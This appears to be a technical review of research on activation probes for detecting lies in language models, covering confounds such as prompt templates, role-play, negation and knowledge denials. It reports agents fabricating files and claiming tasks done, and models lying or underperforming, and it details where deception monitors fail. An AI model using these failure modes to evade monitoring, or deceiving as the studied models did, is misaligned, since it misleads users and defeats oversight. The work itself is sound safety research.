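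The table compares this result with the controls. All figures are AUROCs across the five models.

| What the probe had to work with | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest variants, best layer | 0.9997–1.000 |
| The same activations with shuffled labels | 0.495–0.500 |
| Response length only | 0.487–0.522 |
| Variety of vocabulary only | 0.577–0.591 |
| The original model, before fine-tuning | 0.720–0.838 |
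| Two variants trained on data unrelated to honesty | 0.99–1.00 |
| Honest and dishonest variants, reworded questions | 0.52–0.59 |

Length and vocabulary don't explain the separation. Matching the two classes for length lowered AUROC by at most 0.003, and splitting the data so that no question appeared in both the training and test sets lowered it by at most 0.02.

A more serious problem is that a probe could almost perfectly tell apart the two variants trained on unrelated data, from the first layer onward, even though they differed only in which random subset of examples they had learned from. Any two rounds of fine-tuning may therefore produce activations that a probe can separate, whatever the training data was about.

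Zolfaghari argues that this "fingerprint" is largely distinct from the honesty signal, because the two directions have an average cosine below 0.05. But two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions have a cosine near zero anyway, so if each pair of variants has its own fingerprint, the honesty direction could simply be the fingerprint of the honest and dishonest pair. An experimenter could test this by training several honest and several dishonest variants, then checking whether the probe works on a pair it wasn't trained on.

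The results on new questions are inconclusive. On MMLU, a benchmark of school and university subjects, the probes still scored above 0.99 for four of the models and 0.91 for the smallest, Pythia-1.4B. On reworded TruthfulQA questions, they did little better than chance. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the wording of the training questions, though it would be odd for an honesty signal to survive a change of subject but not a change of phrasing. Another possible cause is that the rewording test used different LoRA settings, since Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment. A probe that had learned to recognize two particular sets of weights would do well on MMLU but could fail once those weights changed.

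The row for the original model may be the most relevant to a monitor, because a monitor in use reads activations from one set of weights. When Zolfaghari ran correct and incorrect answers through the original model, AUROC was only 0.72 to 0.84. Even these scores don't measure lie detection, because the original model had not written the answers. Zolfaghari also doesn't claim that the dishonest variants retained knowledge of the correct answers.

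The experiment also shows that a probe can rank examples perfectly with almost no margin. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, where AUROC was 1.000, the centers of the two classes were about 0.05 apart, while the average activation had a length of about 31. The margin can't exceed half the distance between the centers, so R/γ is more than 1,200 and Novikoff's bound allows about 1.5 million mistakes. Zolfaghari rescaled the coordinates before training the probes, which changes this ratio and may greatly reduce it. But in the model's own units, the gap between the classes is tiny, and a little random noise was enough to make them less distinct.

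### Agents that have not yet lied

Researchers can induce deception through instructions or fine-tuning, but Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, studied agents that misled users without any instruction or incentive to do so. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it couldn't complete properly, for example because a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. In some runs the agent reported the problem, but in others it guessed or fabricated the missing file and presented the task as done. For each run, the researchers used only activations from steps before the agent's honesty or deception first became visible.

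They trained their detector on 1,500 runs and tested it on 500, with half of each set deceptive. The detector is more complex than a linear probe. It averages the activations in every layer over the steps so far, passes them through a learned network, and measures whether the result is more like the honest training runs or the deceptive ones. Its AUROC was 0.894 when it used every step before the decisive one, and 0.904 when it left out the last seven. Only longer runs have that many earlier steps, so the two figures may cover different mixes of tasks.

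Detection improves during a run. When Li and colleagues applied the same detectors to the first step alone, the average AUROC was 0.512, close to chance, compared with 0.800 after ten steps. The information might be present earlier in a form these detectors can't use, since they were trained on later steps.

It's unclear whether the detectors pick up a plan to deceive that forms gradually or only what has happened so far in the run, which activations also reflect. An agent that has hit four dead ends may be more likely to fabricate a result than one that has hit one. Li and colleagues discouraged the detector from relying on differences between types of task, but runs of the same type can still differ in how many dead ends the agent hit. They labeled behavior, not intent, and describe the signals as predictors of what the agent will do. Comparing the detectors with a classifier that reads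 only the transcript up to the same step would show how much the activations add.

Li and colleagues also tried changing the agent's behavior. When the detector flagged a run, they shifted the activations in the direction from the average deceptive run to the average honest one. Of the 216 flagged runs that would otherwise have been deceptive, 121 became honest, which suggests that the direction has some influence on the outcome. However, 13 of the 48 flagged runs that would have been honest became deceptive, so some of the changes may come simply from disturbing the activations. The detector's false-positive rate was 19%, since it flagged 48 of the 250 honest runs.

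### Looking for the gap

For a rough estimate, suppose honest and deceptive scores each follow a bell curve, with equal widths and equal numbers of examples. The combined scores then form a single peak unless the two centers are more than two standard deviations apart, as in Ben-David and colleagues' example. A gap of two standard deviations corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92.

The agent detector falls just short of this, and so does the Goldowsky-Dill probe, for which Cooney and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.91 on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. If the bell curves fit, the honest and deceptive scores together form a single hump in each case, with no dip that an unlabeled method could find. Wrong labels could hide a gap by lowering the AUROC. At Zolfaghari's lowest AUROC, 0.9997, the centers are almost five standard deviations apart and the density halfway between them is about a tenth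 of its peak, but this clear gap is between two sets of weights.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) looked for clusters directly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct judged statements as true or false after being told to be truthful, told to be deceptive, or given neither instruction. Under all three conditions, linear probes could predict the model's answer from the activations just before it, including on topics absent from the probes' training data. The probes did best around layer 14 of Llama and layer 21 of Gemma.

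These probes separate "True" answers from "False" ones, regardless of whether the model is being honest. An honest answer that calls a true statement "True" falls on the same side of the boundary as a lie that calls a false statement "True".

Long and colleagues plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. For simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", the true and false statements formed distinct groups by the middle layers of Llama, whatever the instruction. For more varied claims, the groups merged in every layer. Long and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary and grammar, which account for most of the variation among longer sentences. Probes trained on the simple statements still had some success with the varied ones, so true and false claims can be partly separated even where the plot shows no gap between them. A gap might exist in directions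 that the plot leaves out.

They had more success with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. On one set of varied claims, they picked the two features in each layer whose average activity differed most between the truthful and deceptive instructions. When plotted on these features, the two conditions formed separate groups in layers 16 and 32. But finding the features required labels, and the groups correspond to different prompts, so the features may respond to the word "dishonest" in the instruction rather than to anything the model does as a result.

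The instruction is also an unreliable label for the response. On simple statements, the deceptive instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B's share of correct answers from 97% to 10%, so Llama mostly obeyed. Mistral-7B, given the same instruction, still answered 92% correctly. Labeling responses by instruction would count those correct answers as deceptive. On statements that joined two claims with "or", Llama got about 53% right under every instruction, so its wrong answers there could easily be honest mistakes.

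## Do probes separate deception, or the words and roles that go with it?

Deceptive training examples usually differ from honest ones in more than honesty. They may follow a different instruction, come from a different character or use different words. If one of these differences is easier to detect than the deception itself, a linear probe will rely mostly on that difference, as a small calculation shows.

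Suppose each activation has two features, each with independent random noise of standard deviation 1. The first is a template cue, which reflects how the prompt is worded and averages 10 units higher in deceptive training examples than in honest ones. The second is a deception cue, which averages only 2 units higher. Because the noise is equal and independent, the best linear direction is the difference between the class averages, so the probe's weights are (10, 2). The average scores of the two classes then differ by 10 × 10 + 2 × 2 = 104, and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of √(10² + 2²) ≈ 10.2. The classes are more than ten standard deviations apart, so the AUROC is 1.000 to any precision a test could measure.

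Now suppose the monitor is applied to honest and deceptive responses that share one template. The template cue no longer differs between them, but its noise still enters the score with a weight of 10. The average scores differ by only 2 × 2 = 4, or 0.39 standard deviations. For two bell curves whose means are d standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The monitor's AUROC is therefore 0.61, while a probe that used only the deception cue would have d = 2 and an AUROC of 0.92.

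If the template cue reverses, so that honest responses now carry the wording that used to go with deception, the difference becomes −100 + 4 = −96 and the AUROC drops to almost 0. A reversal of only 0.4 units puts the probe at chance, and beyond that it ranks honest responses as more deceptive.

Testing on held-out examples from the training source can't show whether a probe uses the deception cue, because a probe that ignored the cue completely would misclassify only about one example in 3.5 million. Clustering wouldn't show it either, because the only gap in the data is between templates.

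### The word "not"

A probe could separate true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" from false ones such as "The city of Paris is in Japan" by whether the city and country go together. Adding "not" reverses this cue, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false even though the city and country go together.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early methods for reading a model's beliefs from its activations. One was a classifier that separated true statements from false ones, and it failed on negated versions of the same statements. They tested only one model, LLaMA 30b, according to their shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes their conclusion and proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. It trained probes on affirmative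 statements and tested them on negated ones in six Llama models, but it counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a low bar.

The choice of layer may explain part of this disagreement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they separated true from false almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. Probes from the middle layers worked on negated statements too.

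Poulis and colleagues traced the change with two directions, one whose meaning flips under negation and one whose meaning doesn't. At layer 7, the first explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the second about 10%. They explained equal amounts at layer 12, and the second explained more in later layers. The truth direction would therefore seem to fail on negation if an experimenter tested only layer 7, but not if they tested only a later layer.

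How clearly true and false statements separate also depends on the task. When Poulis and colleagues plotted activations from layer 25 along the probe's direction, true and false statements about single cities formed clearly separate groups. For statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, the true and false ones mixed almost completely. These probes classify statements that a model reads, so the experiment doesn't involve lying. But researchers have built lie detectors from the same kind of data, and these can have the same weakness.

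### One template for every lie

Testing a probe on new topics can leave the strongest cue in place, such as the framing of the prompt. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct 12 questions each about geography, science and history. The model answered each question twice, once when asked plainly and once inside a fiction game that called for a wrong answer. A probe trained on one subject separated lies from honest answers in the other two with an AUROC of 1.000, for all six pairs of training and test subjects.

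Nyoma warns that every lie came from the same role-play template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The probe may have detected the template rather than deception. Switching from geography to history changes the facts but not the template, so perfect transfer would be expected in either case.

Two other results in *Rift* fit the template explanation. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, including the earliest, where Poulis and colleagues found mostly surface features. When Nyoma added the deception direction to the activations behind honest answers, the model produced odd fictional text, such as "Snowfall" in place of Everest, rather than plausible lies. Subtracting the direction from the activations behind lies restored the truth in none of eight cases. Nyoma concludes that deception can be read from activations but not controlled through them. A direction that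 mainly encodes "we are playing a fiction game" would behave the same way.

Nyoma then added a second kind of lie, from a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. To compare three small models from different families, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. A probe trained on one game and tested on the other had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within a model family, and 0.821 when the family changed as well. The probe must therefore detect something beyond the wording of one template, but this may be the request for a falsehood, which both games contain, or the length of the prompt. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the lie prompts, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near 0. Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to padding,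 so Nyoma leaves that case unresolved.

*Rift* also proposes a measure that needs no probe, called residual rank. It is the share of a response's activations that their eight strongest directions fail to capture:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The σ's are the singular values of the activation matrix, in descending order. Nyoma trained a small GPT-2 model to answer correctly by default and falsely when the prompt contained a trigger. A control model learned only those false answers. Residual rank averaged 0.165 for the first model's false answers and 0.077 for the control's. Nyoma attributes the difference to a conflict between the lies and the true answers the first model had also learned.

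But only the lies had the trigger in their prompts. The first model's honest answers, also without the trigger, averaged 0.076, almost the same as the control. The trigger alone could explain the whole difference, especially since residual rank tends to rise with the number of tokens. A control model trained and tested with the trigger would distinguish its effect from that of lying. In the later results on larger models, lies had a higher residual rank than honest answers to the same question in every pair. Those results don't depend on a trigger, but the lie prompts contain a game that the honest prompts lack.

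### Characters who reject the facts

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked at role-play directly. They gave three models 15 characters who reject established facts, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the *Star Trek* Federation. The models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions on which the character and reality disagree, once in character and once as a helpful assistant, for 8,916 responses in all.

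Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says. By the definition used so far, many of these answers are fiction rather than lies, and the researchers concede that they aren't clear cases of deception. They argue that a monitor should flag the answers anyway, because users see the same false content either way. The answers are a good test of which cues a probe uses, whether or not one accepts this argument.

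Most of eight published probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama-3.3-70B when each answer followed the prompt that produced it. But a probe could label the answers from the prompt alone, because every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true one followed the assistant's. So von Klinski and colleagues placed both the true and false answers after the character's prompt. After "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", for instance, the probe had to distinguish a statement that the Moon landing was real from a statement that it was faked.

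They also built three tests in which a suspected cue works against the truth:

- Likelihood: the model has just played many rounds of a quiz that rewards wrong answers, so the false answer is the more probable continuation.
- Belief: the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but its instructions leave it free to disagree with her.
- Compliance: the model must answer in square brackets, and the choice for 7 + 6 is between "(13)" and "[11]".

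The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for five of the earlier probes, including a chat version of one, and for a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues propose.

| What the probe's training data contained | Own prompt | Character's prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
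| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The new probe, with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first row is the instruction-pair probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and its training data may explain why it fell below chance. Every statement in that data is true, and those that follow an instruction to be dishonest are labeled "deceptive". These statements differ from the rest by disobeying their instruction, so a probe that detected disobedience would fit the data well. It would also flag "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and a flat-earther who says that the Earth is round.

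The "Did you lie?" probe had the largest drop in the table, from 0.901 to 0.328. The probe scored 0.991 when von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, so unnatural text isn't the cause. On Gemma 4 31B, the same probe scored at least 0.990 on all three cue tests but only 0.171 after the character's prompt, so an unidentified cue must be responsible for that low score.

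The new probe trains on simple true and false statements, plus yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. One example tells the model to answer "No" to every question and asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training label for "Yes" is "honest", even though "Yes" disobeys the instruction. These questions make up a third of the data and account for the improvement, since a version without the extra chemistry topic did equally well.

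The two-feature example shows why a third can be enough. Suppose the template cue points the wrong way in a third of the training examples. The cue's class averages are then closer together, and the cue varies far more within each class. The linear rule that best separates the averages relative to this spread gives the cue a weight of about 0.14 instead of 10, while the other feature's weight stays at about 2. The rule's AUROC is 0.92 where the cue is absent and 0.82 where the cue fully reverses.

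An experimenter can only do this for cues that someone has thought of. Even after the repair, the probe had trouble with fictional worlds. On Gemma 3 27B, it scored only 0.693 for a British wizard from the *Harry Potter* books after the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's perfect scores on the three cue tests are less impressive because they designed the training data with those cues in mind.

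Such a probe may detect whether a statement is false or whether the model disbelieves it. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the default assistant answers correctly, so in their data a statement is false exactly when the model disbelieves it. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates these possibilities. Four models of up to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics and film questions, then judged whether their own answers were correct. Lu fitted directions to correctness labels on one subject and applied them to the other. In all eight comparisons, the directions tended to rank wrong answers that the model had judged correct above right answers that it had judged wrong.

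This confound is encouraging for lie detection, since a lie depends on what the model believes rather than on what is true. But Lu's models were answering sincerely, so the experiment doesn't show that the signal persists when a model says the opposite of what it believes.

### "I do not know the answer"

Some lies contain no false statement about the world. A model that says it doesn't know something may be lying or telling the truth, in the same words. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers written by four open-weight models. One of its seven datasets, the harm-pressure knowledge report (HP-KR), contains lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it knew.

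The benchmark's own probe, trained on instruction pairs and applied at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, had an AUROC of 0.12 on HP-KR. The composition of the dataset goes a long way toward explaining this figure. Of 139 lies, 125 deny knowledge. Of 2,000 honest answers, only 135 do. A rule that calls every denial a lie, without looking at any activation, would therefore have an AUROC of

(125/139 + 1,865/2,000) / 2 = 0.916.

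A rule that treats a denial as a sign of lying scores 0.916, and the opposite rule would score 0.084. The probe's 0.12 is close to 0.084, so it may show only that the probe gives low scores to denials. A probe trained in the same way scored 0.936 at layer 40, only 0.02 above the first rule. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, that probe caught none of the 139 lies.

HP-KR also shows how a cluster can mislead a monitor that learns from few labels. Of the 260 denials, 48% are lies. If the denials form a cluster and an annotator labels only one of them, the monitor will learn to treat them all the same way. It will miss 125 of the 139 lies if the labeled denial is honest, or flag 135 honest answers if it is a lie.

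### Directions built from roles

One way to avoid the quirks of a dataset is to build a direction without using any dataset of lies. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama-3.2-3B play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. Every role answered the same ten questions about what to disclose at work. For each role, they averaged the activations at layer 14 over all the words of all its answers, which gave one vector per role. The persona direction is the average of the deceptive roles' vectors minus the average of the honest roles' vectors:

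d = mean(deceptive roles) − mean(honest roles)

To score new responses, they used d as the weights of a linear probe.

This method needs no labeled lies and uses no test data to compute the direction, so the direction can't fit the quirks of a particular benchmark. Averaging over roles should also cancel out what is specific to any one role. Mahadik and Skapars, who tested only two small models, found that the direction was useful on unseen datasets. For most pairs of datasets, probes restricted to the three directions along which the roles varied most also transferred better than probes on full activations, though they did worse on the dataset they were trained on.

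However, averaging doesn't cancel what all the deceptive roles share. If all eight speak evasively, evasive speech becomes part of the direction. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the method for four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, with more questions and ten additional roles. Four of the new roles know an answer and deny it, three sincerely don't know, and three know and say so.

On Llama, the extended direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 across the datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. It also outperformed such probes on Mistral and Gemma, but not on Qwen, where it scored 0.453 against 0.559. These results give some support to the argument for role-play. Directions built from randomly chosen roles did worse, so the choice of roles matters.

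Other results cast doubt on whether the direction isolates deception. One direction contrasted flatterers and yes-men with critics and skeptics, and used no deceptive roles. With HP-KR left out, it averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Llama, while the extended direction averaged 0.917. An ordinary probe trained on several datasets together also matched the extended direction there. In a lie-detection competition, the extended direction averaged 0.705 over eight datasets, while a standard instruction-pair probe averaged 0.784.

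Al Zami and colleagues also added the persona direction to Llama's activations while it answered 27 prompts that gave it something to hide. Its average disclosure score fell from 0.48 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two random directions had no such effect. But the answers also began to sound like the deceptive characters, so the direction may lower disclosure by way of that speaking style.

On HP-KR, the original persona direction scored 0.148 at layer 20 of Llama, much like the benchmark's probe. The extended direction scored 0.882 at layer 20 and 0.912 at layer 40, but this improvement may not reflect better detection of deception. A direction built only from the ten new roles flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials of knowledge and none of the honest claims to know, so it was detecting the words "I don't know". All four new deceptive roles deny knowledge, but only three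 of the six honest ones do, which makes denials more common on the deceptive side. Comparing the four deceptive roles with only the three sincerely ignorant ones would remove much of that difference.

Al Zami and colleagues found similar evidence when they increased the number of questions from 30 to 150 to make the role-play more varied. The AUROC on HP-KR fell by 0.134, mostly because of questions to which honest roles truthfully replied that they didn't know. Honest roles now used the words of a denial more often, so those words became a weaker sign of deception and the direction lost its advantage.

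### The same sentence, honest and deceptive

The cleanest test keeps only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these replies are lies and 112 are honest. Because their wording is identical, a detector has to use something else to tell them apart.

Al Zami and colleagues compared each detector with 1,000 random directions. They call the middle 95% of the random AUROCs the random band, and they count a detector as successful only if it scores above the band's upper edge. On all of HP-KR, at layer 40, that edge was 0.926, so a random direction can score as high as a very good lie detector. On the identical replies, the edge was 0.733. If the two groups of replies came from the same distribution, samples of this size would rarely give an AUROC above 0.58. The activations must therefore differ systematically along directions that carry much of their variance.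 The cause could be the subject of the question, since the lies and the honest denials answer different questions.

The three main persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721 on Llama's identical replies, no better than the best random directions.

Another approach is to study whether the model knows the answer, since that is the difference between a false denial and a true one. Researchers can do this without collecting any lies. Al Zami and colleagues used 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 about private, unrecorded details of real places, which nobody could answer. They put each question into HP-KR's format and wrote the model's reply themselves, using the same two denials after every question. The knowledge direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of questions. The wording of the replies can't contribute to this direction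 because it is the same for both sets.

The table gives AUROCs at each model's middle layer. Al Zami and colleagues had to reconstruct the sets for Qwen and Gemma, and Gemma's replies share only their opening sentence.

| Model | Lies | Honest denials | Upper edge of random band | Extended persona direction | Instruction-pair probe | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 | 112 | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.779 | 0.793 |
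| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 494 | 729 | 0.755 | 0.760 | 0.766 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 435 | 128 | 0.584 | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.602 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34 | 85 | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.481 | 0.585 |

The knowledge direction scores above the band on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly above it on Qwen. It does not score above the band on Gemma, but 34 lies are too few for that result to be conclusive. The Mistral result is the strongest because Mistral has the most examples and the direction also outperforms the ordinary probe. On Llama, the direction and the probe do not differ significantly. The original persona direction also scored above the band on Mistral, at 0.784, so in at least one model a persona direction responds to more than wording.

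It is less certain that the direction measures knowledge. The two sets of questions differ in topic and form, and a classifier that saw only their text could tell them apart 95% of the time. Also, the honest denials in HP-KR concern questions that have answers the model does not know, whereas the questions used to find the direction have answers that nobody could know. A small experiment on Llama offers some causal support. When Al Zami and colleagues subtracted the direction from the activations, the model denied knowing answers in 70% of cases instead of 5%, although it still gave those answers when tested. Random directions of the same size raised denials by at most 10 percentage points. The researchers regard this experiment as only suggestive.

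The direction is also narrow. For Llama, it scored 0.865 on all of HP-KR, but removing the part that responds to the wording of a denial cut this to 0.349. On the identical replies, removing that part changed the score only from 0.793 to 0.792. Al Zami and colleagues therefore count only this controlled comparison as evidence.

They also tried model organisms trained to know the user's gender and deny knowing it. To check for clues in the text, they fed the same transcripts through the original model from before this training. On Llama, the knowledge direction scored 0.861 in the trained model, just above a band that reached 0.824, and 0.629 in the original. On Mistral, it scored 0.440 in the trained model, below chance. On a separate set of Gemma's own lies, which were not specifically about knowledge, it scored 0.236.

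## Is there one cluster of deception or many?

The knowledge direction detects some lies that deny knowledge but fails on other lies. This may be because the data used to find it covered only one kind of lie, and broader data could produce a general detector. Or different kinds of lie may have little in common inside the model, in which case a monitor would need labeled examples of each kind. Researchers have found evidence for both explanations.

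### Matching the probe to the kind of lie

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for many kinds of deception rather than one in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They varied the instructions used to train Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction-pair probe. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a pair of prompts for each of 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including bluffs, white lies and concealment. For concealment, the honest prompt tells the model to be open about the basis for its claims, and the deceptive one tells it to hide how it knows things or leave out context. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on each pair, using activations from Gemma-2-9B, and tested the probes on ten datasets of that model's own responses.

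The table gives AUROCs for five of the ten datasets and the average of all ten.

| Dataset | Generic probe | Best of the 16 probes |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Producing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Underperforming on tests | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

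Natarajan and colleagues also used 150 held-out responses to choose the single probe that worked best overall, but it averaged only 0.721. When they instead trained a probe on 80% of one dataset and tested it on the other 20%, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Almost every dataset therefore has a boundary that a probe can learn, but no single pair of prompts produced a boundary that works for all of them.

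The figure of 0.797 is an upper bound on what matching these probes to datasets can achieve, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset by its score on that same dataset. Some of these probes will have scored best partly by luck. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, and at that size a probe with a true AUROC of 0.70 typically scores between 0.63 and 0.77. If 16 such probes made independent errors, the best of them would score about 0.83 on average, even though all 16 are equally good. The real inflation is probably much smaller, since most of the datasets are larger and the probes' scores are correlated. Reaching 0.797 would also require an operator to know which kind of deception to expect.

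Two checks suggest that the differences between probes are partly real. When Natarajan and colleagues chose a probe using one half of a dataset, it ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated a test set for each of the 16 kinds of deception, so they knew in advance which probe should match. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 kinds, compared with about three by chance, and beat the generic probe on 12. However, many probes did well on several of these test sets, including probes meant for other kinds of deception.

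Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, factual statements, layers and choices of token to find out what matters most in building one. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7% and the statements 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt's share was 71.0%. They conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a lie. A simpler explanation is that only the prompt differs between the two classes in the training data, so changing it changes what the probe learns, whether that is an intent or a manner of speaking. The shares also depend on the range of options, and the researchers had dozens of prompt pairs but compared only three layers.

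The 16 named types of deception may not correspond to 16 mechanisms. Natarajan and colleagues correlated the probes' scores across all the test responses and found that the deception probes formed four groups. One group contains the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, with an average correlation of 0.85. The probe for counterfeits is alone in its group, even though its deceptive prompt is nearly the same as the one for forgery. The counterfeits prompt asks for fake sources or evidence, and the forgery prompt asks for fabricated details or evidence. If such similar requests produce very different probes, the groups may reflect the wording of the prompts as much as the model's ways of deceiving. The analysis also grouped probes rather than responses, so it doesn't show that the responses form clusters.

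### Five kinds of truth and two awkward kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that failed transfer doesn't rule out a general direction, because a probe trained on one kind of lie may simply not find it. They assembled true and false statements of five types:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
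- logical, such as what follows if A implies B and B implies C;
- fictional, such as who carried the One Ring to Mordor;
- ethical, where the model calls an action wrong or not wrong.

On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of the five types worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. True and false statements followed the same request, so the probe could not use the prompt's wording to tell them apart. This is good evidence that the five types share a component, though the researchers supplied the statements. Poulis and colleagues found more limited sharing. Instructing the model to judge whether a statement was correct was alone enough to change the truth directions and how well they transferred between tasks.

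The five-type probes failed on two other datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The first covers sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked again after an invented expert had named an answer. A response counts as a lie if the model switches from its original answer to the expert's, and as honest if the expert had named the model's original answer. In the second dataset, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects a false statement and a true one counts as a lie.

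It's debatable whether either dataset contains lies. An expert's opinion is a reason to change one's mind, so some of the sycophantic answers may be sincere. Llama also switched more often when it had been less confident at first, as a sincere reasoner would. But Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had originally answered confidently, or correctly. The expectation-inverted data labels true statements as deceptive, but a true statement that the model believes isn't a lie by the definition used so far. A perfect truth detector would get all of these labels backwards and score 0. The probes scored 0.55, which suggests that the instruction also disturbs the signal they rely on.

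Ying and colleagues then trained one linear probe on all the datasets: the five types, the two awkward ones, and tests of role-play, insider trading and deliberate underperformance. It did about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on a single dataset. They conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one kind picks up a mixture of the two.

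### One boundary around several clusters

A probe trained on several kinds of lie can detect them all even if the kinds have nothing in common. Suppose that lies of kind A raise one feature by 4 units, lies of kind B raise another feature by 4 units, and both features have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe trained on A uses only A's feature, so its AUROC is 0.998 on A and 0.5 on B. A probe trained on both kinds combines two separate detectors by adding the features together, and its AUROC is 0.977 on each kind.

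If lies of kind C raise a third feature, the joint probe's AUROC on them is 0.5. Including C in the training data would fix this but slightly lower the AUROC on A and B, because every score includes the noise from every feature. With ten unrelated kinds, the AUROC on each would fall to 0.81.

In this example, honest responses are centered on (0, 0), lies of kind A on (4, 0) and lies of kind B on (0, 4). The two kinds of lie are 5.7 units from each other and only 4 units from the honest responses. One boundary separates the honest responses from both kinds of lie, but there are three clusters, so a method that looks for two groups could easily put A with the honest responses and leave B by itself. If a joint probe succeeds, that is therefore evidence for one boundary, but not for one cluster of deception.

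Ying and colleagues raise a similar possibility. They added truth directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it compared right and wrong answers. Adding most of the dataset-specific directions shifted the model slightly toward the right answer, while adding the general direction shifted it slightly toward the wrong one. They suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's output. A monitor could still use the general direction, since it only has to read activations.

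### Measuring how well two probes agree

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. In high dimensions this can be very misleading, because it gives equal importance to every coordinate, including those that barely change from one response to the next. Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this. For probes with weights a and b, it is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb)).

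Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Removing Σ gives the ordinary cosine. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the full expression is their correlation.

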